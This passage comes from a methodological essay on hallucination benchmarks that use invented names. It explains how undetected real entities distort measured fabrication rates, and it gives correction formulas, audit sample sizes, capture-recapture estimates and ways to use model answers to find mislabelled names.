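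| Share of real names | Corrected rate if K is 43% | Corrected rate if K is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

If the web search left almost no real names in the test set, the model's score is about right. If 2.6% of the remaining names were real, at least half of the model's apparent fabrications may have been answers about real businesses, events or products. The same share would change Mistral 7B's score of 77.98% on these names by only about 0.4 points.

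A low score also limits how many of the test entities can be real, because the true fabrication rate can't be negative. Llama 3.1 405B scored 2.28%. If it gives details about 43% of the real names, those names can make up at most 2.28/43, or 5.3%, of the set. If it gives details about 80%, the limit is 2.9%. A tester can get a useful limit this way from any model that scores low and is known to answer questions about obscure things.

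The Apertus models show how the distortion grows as models improve. According to Xu and colleagues, Apertus 1.0 8B abstained on 27.0% of the generated names in the *HalluLens* test, and its successor, released in 2026, abstained on 87.1%. The fabrication rate thus fell from 73.0% to 12.9%. The share of Wikipedia questions that the model attempted fell only from 90.6% to 86.7%, so the improvement doesn't come from refusing everything. If 2.6% of the names were real, the corrected fabrication rates would be 72.5% and 10.9%, and the real names would account for 0.5 points of the old rate and 2.0 points of the new one.

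The 70B version of Apertus 1.5 scored 12.1%, 0.8 points better than the 8B version. Xu and colleagues found that switching to another judge changed the rates by up to two points, so the choice of judge can affect this comparison as much as undetected real names would. They also warn against comparing their scores with those published by Bang and colleagues.

Some recent models score higher than this. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) ran the invented-name test on LLaDA2.0-mini, which writes by refining a whole passage in steps instead of adding one word at a time, and on Ling-mini-2.0, a conventional model. LLaDA fabricated 39.25% of the time and Ling 80.20%. LLaDA used the phrase "As of now, there is no..." in 564 of its 1,215 refusals, and the study leaves open whether it detects gaps in its knowledge better or has learned to refuse more. A general habit of refusing would lower K as well as F,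 so undetected real entities would also add less to LLaDA's measured fabrication rate than to Ling's.

The strongest models of 2026 may fabricate much less in ordinary conversation. *PhantomFill* (2026) gave models engagement counts but no reply text, and recorded whether they made up the replies. When they could answer in free text, Claude Opus 4.8 never did so in 40 trials and GPT-5.5 did so once. These rates don't carry over directly to invented entities, because the experiment tested missing input. But if a model's rate for invented entities were equally low, a few undetected real entities in the test set could account for most of its measured fabrications. GPT-5.5 fabricated every time when it had to fill in a form with required fields, which is a much larger effect than undetected real entities could have.

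Models still fabricate at high rates when given programming requests. Dasu and colleagues found that confident fabrication was the most common behaviour of all 17 models they tested. If 2.6% of their invented npm packages actually existed and the models wrote code for every one of those, the measured rate of 94% would overstate the true rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### When models treat real and invented names alike

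The error disappears when K equals F. This is most likely when the real entities are so obscure that the model has read little or nothing about them.

A comparison by Jung and Gonen gives this idea some support. They asked eight models about invented names, rare real names that occurred at most 15 times in the text collection Dolma, and common real names that occurred there at least 500 times. Across 64 settings, each combining one model, one of four question types and one of two sets of names, the correlation between abstention rates for invented and rare names was 0.755. For invented and common names, it was only 0.322.

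The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. With common names, they more often treated the thing as real but declined to give the requested detail, for example because a general concept has no single place of origin.

Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones. That is reasonable for studying which models and questions cause trouble, but a correlation does not show that the two rates are equal. Suppose a model abstains on 90%, 80% and 70% of invented names in three settings, and on 50%, 40% and 30% of rare real names. The correlation is perfect, yet K is 40 points above F in all three settings. If 2.6% of the supposedly invented names were real, each measured fabrication rate would be about one point too high.

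The names that remain in *PHANTOMBENCH* should distort the rate less than this example suggests. Any real entities among them had no exact match in Dolma, so models are probably even less familiar with them than with the rare names. But a model may have read a great deal about real entities that usually go by another name, such as the storms called Ava, and K could be high for those.

A few undetected real terms could distort some of the results in that collection. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date of origin for only 10 of a sample of 1,060 invented terms (0.94%). If a few of those 10 were real terms with known origins, the model's true fabrication rate would be noticeably lower.

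K and F diverge when a model has web search, because it can find a real shop's pages. The error is largest when K is high and F is low.

Testers can measure K directly by collecting real but obscure entities of the same kind, asking about them with the same wording, and giving the answers to the same judge with the same instructions. If the invented entities are bookshops, the real ones could be 200 small bookshops in the same cities. The estimate does not need to be precise when c is small, because the formula multiplies K by c. With c at 2.6%, an error of 10 percentage points in K changes the corrected rate by less than 0.3 points.

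### Wrong labels in other benchmarks

An undetected real entity is a label error, because the test's answer key lists it as nonexistent. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for code efficiency, cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the figure was 6%. A test set with 2.6% real entities would not be unusual by comparison.

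Wrong labels did little harm while models made many mistakes of their own. As models approach a perfect score, wrong labels account for a growing share of their apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked these errors by hand on several older benchmarks. On most of them, wrong labels or bad questions caused the majority of errors, and on one they caused 93%. But almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark after the researchers had cleaned it.

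The arithmetic for invented entities is similar. In the model A example, 2.6% of the entities are real, and they account for 52% of the measured fabrications. They would account for only 5% if the model had a true fabrication rate of 40% and the same K.

Cleaning a benchmark usually changes scores more than rankings. *BigO(Bench)* reports that a stricter version of HumanEval, a programming test, cut pass rates by up to 28.9% but changed the order only of models that were nearly tied. Undetected real entities also have a limited effect on rankings. If they make up 2.6% of the test entities, they can't reverse the order of two models whose true fabrication rates differ by more than 2.7 points, even if one model gives details about every real entity and the other about none.

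*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that when more than 20% of labels are wrong, the cause is probably the instructions given to annotators rather than carelessness. It also found that correcting systematic errors markedly raised models' scores. By the same reasoning, if many invented names turn out to be real, the tester should change how the names are made before adding another check.

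### Estimating how many real entities remain

The simplest way to estimate c is to audit a random sample of the finished set. The tester investigates each sampled entity far more thoroughly than the original checks did, searching in local languages, checking several registers and perhaps making a telephone call.

If the audit finds no real entity among n items, c could still be above zero. If c were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 items would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of c for which this chance is exactly 5%:

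$$c_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 items, the limit is 0.99%. With a measured rate of 4.0%, this puts the true rate between 3.0% and 4.0%, whatever K is. That range does not allow for chance in the measured rate. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would have to audit about 3,000 items without finding a real one.

If the audit finds three real entities among 300, the estimate of c is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

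Auditors also miss some real entities. If a thorough investigation detects 80% of them, then finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on their share of the set at about 1.2%, rather than 0.99%. The sample must also be random, and a mixed set needs a separate sample for each kind of entity, because a result for bacteria doesn't apply to bookshops.

The audit has to count the names that belong to real entities. Srinivas and colleagues reported the median number of occurrences, which can't be used to estimate c.

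### Comparing what two checks find

A tester who has run two checks on all the candidates can estimate how many real entities both missed. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a web search finds 40 real entities among 1,000 candidates and a register finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The search thus found 24 of the register's 30, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. If the 40 entities it found are 80% of the total, there are 50. In general, with a and b entities found by the two checks and m found by both, the estimated total is

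$$\hat{R} = \frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together the two checks found 46 real entities (40 + 30 − 24), so they missed about 4. Removing the 46 leaves 954 candidates, so c is about 4/954, or 0.4%.

The result is sensitive to the overlap. With 20 shared entities instead of 24, the estimated total would be 60 and the checks would have missed 10.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the checks miss entities independently of each other. If there were 30 more real entities, all of them shops with no website or register entry, neither check could find them. The counts would not change and the estimate would still be 50, but the true number would be 80. Of these, 34 would remain in the test, making c about 3.6%. Most checks find well-documented entities more easily, so the estimate is usually better read as a minimum. It can also be too high if the checks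 cover different areas, such as English and Portuguese sources, and so rarely find the same entity.

Someone has to read the hits before estimating the total, because a false match that only one check reports makes the estimate too high. Both checks must also cover every candidate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran their web search only on the invented cities that had passed the GeoNames check, so their counts don't show how many cities both checks would have flagged, and the method can't be applied to them.

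### Model answers as leads

The tested models' answers can help a tester find real entities among the test names, especially when the model rarely fabricates. In the model A example, 26 of the 1,000 names are real. The model gives details about 21 of the real ones and about 19 or 20 of the invented ones, so a tester who investigates only those 40 or so answers will find 21 of the 26 real entities. For a model with a true fabrication rate of 40%, the tester would have to read more than 400 answers to find the same 21.

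An invented entity is more likely to be real if several models give the same details about it. If three models from different companies place an invented bookshop on the same street, their training data may well have mentioned the same shop. The models could also have fabricated the same address, since they often make up the same names and packages, so the tester should still verify the address before removing the name.

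Researchers have used models' answers in much the same way to find wrong labels. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from all the answers together. This reveals unusual questions, such as one that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious, the share was 95%.

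The same idea should work for invented names. A name may belong to a real entity if models that rarely fabricate give details about it while less knowledgeable ones abstain. With only two or three models, the pattern will be hard to tell from chance.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) shows how to use models to help check labels without letting their votes decide the result. Word sense disambiguation means choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution. A panel of models ranked 4,917 test items by how strongly the models' answers contradicted the existing label. Human experts then reviewed the highest-ranked items under a rule fixed in advance, without counting the models' votes. On the 211 items whose label changed, the new labels made 190 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers correct and 5 of its correct answers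 wrong. GPT-5.5 can't have memorised the new labels, since they didn't exist when it was trained.

The gain looks larger than it would for a random sample of wrong labels. The models' predictions determined which items the experts reviewed, so the review was most likely to find errors where the models were right. Wrong labels that matched those predictions had little chance of review.

Following up models' answers also can't reveal a real entity that no model describes. Such entities do little harm, because every model abstains on them and the measured rate falls only slightly. It is more serious if the tester follows up only one model's answers. This removes the real entities that model described but leaves those that only its competitors know, so the competitors' correct descriptions are counted as fabrications. Testers should therefore follow up answers from every model in the comparison.

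Real entities found in this way can also reveal that a model has memorised the test. Land found that one reward model (a program that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land considers this consistent with contamination. Likewise, a published test might wrongly list a well-documented company as invented. If a model answers correctly about similar companies but says this one doesn't exist, its training text may have included the test list.

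### How certain a corrected rate is

A tester with estimates of c and K can calculate the corrected rate, but when that rate is near zero, the result is often too uncertain to be very useful. Suppose the measured rate is 4.0%, and the tester can only estimate that c is between 1% and 4% and K is between 60% and 90%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.4%. If the measured rate is 41.0%, the same ranges for c and K give a corrected rate between 39.0% and 40.8%.

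If the three estimates have independent errors, with standard errors σ_M, σ_K and σ_c, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\sigma_F \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2 + c^2\sigma_K^2 + (K-F)^2\sigma_c^2}}{1-c}$$

A test with 1,000 names might have a measured rate of 4.0%, a c of 2.6% with a standard error of 0.5 points, and a K of 80% with a standard error of 10 points. With that many names, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.62 points from sampling. The uncertainty in c contributes 0.39 points and the uncertainty in K contributes 0.26. The corrected rate is 2.0%, with a combined standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 3.5%.

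Using more names would narrow this interval the most, and auditing more of them would help second most. A negative corrected rate usually means the estimate of c or K is too high, though in a small test it can also occur by chance.

The correction adjusts only the total and doesn't identify which answers the judge scored wrongly. If the measured rate is low, checking every entity that any model described is often less work than estimating c precisely, and it also corrects the individual scores. For model A, that means checking about 40 names.
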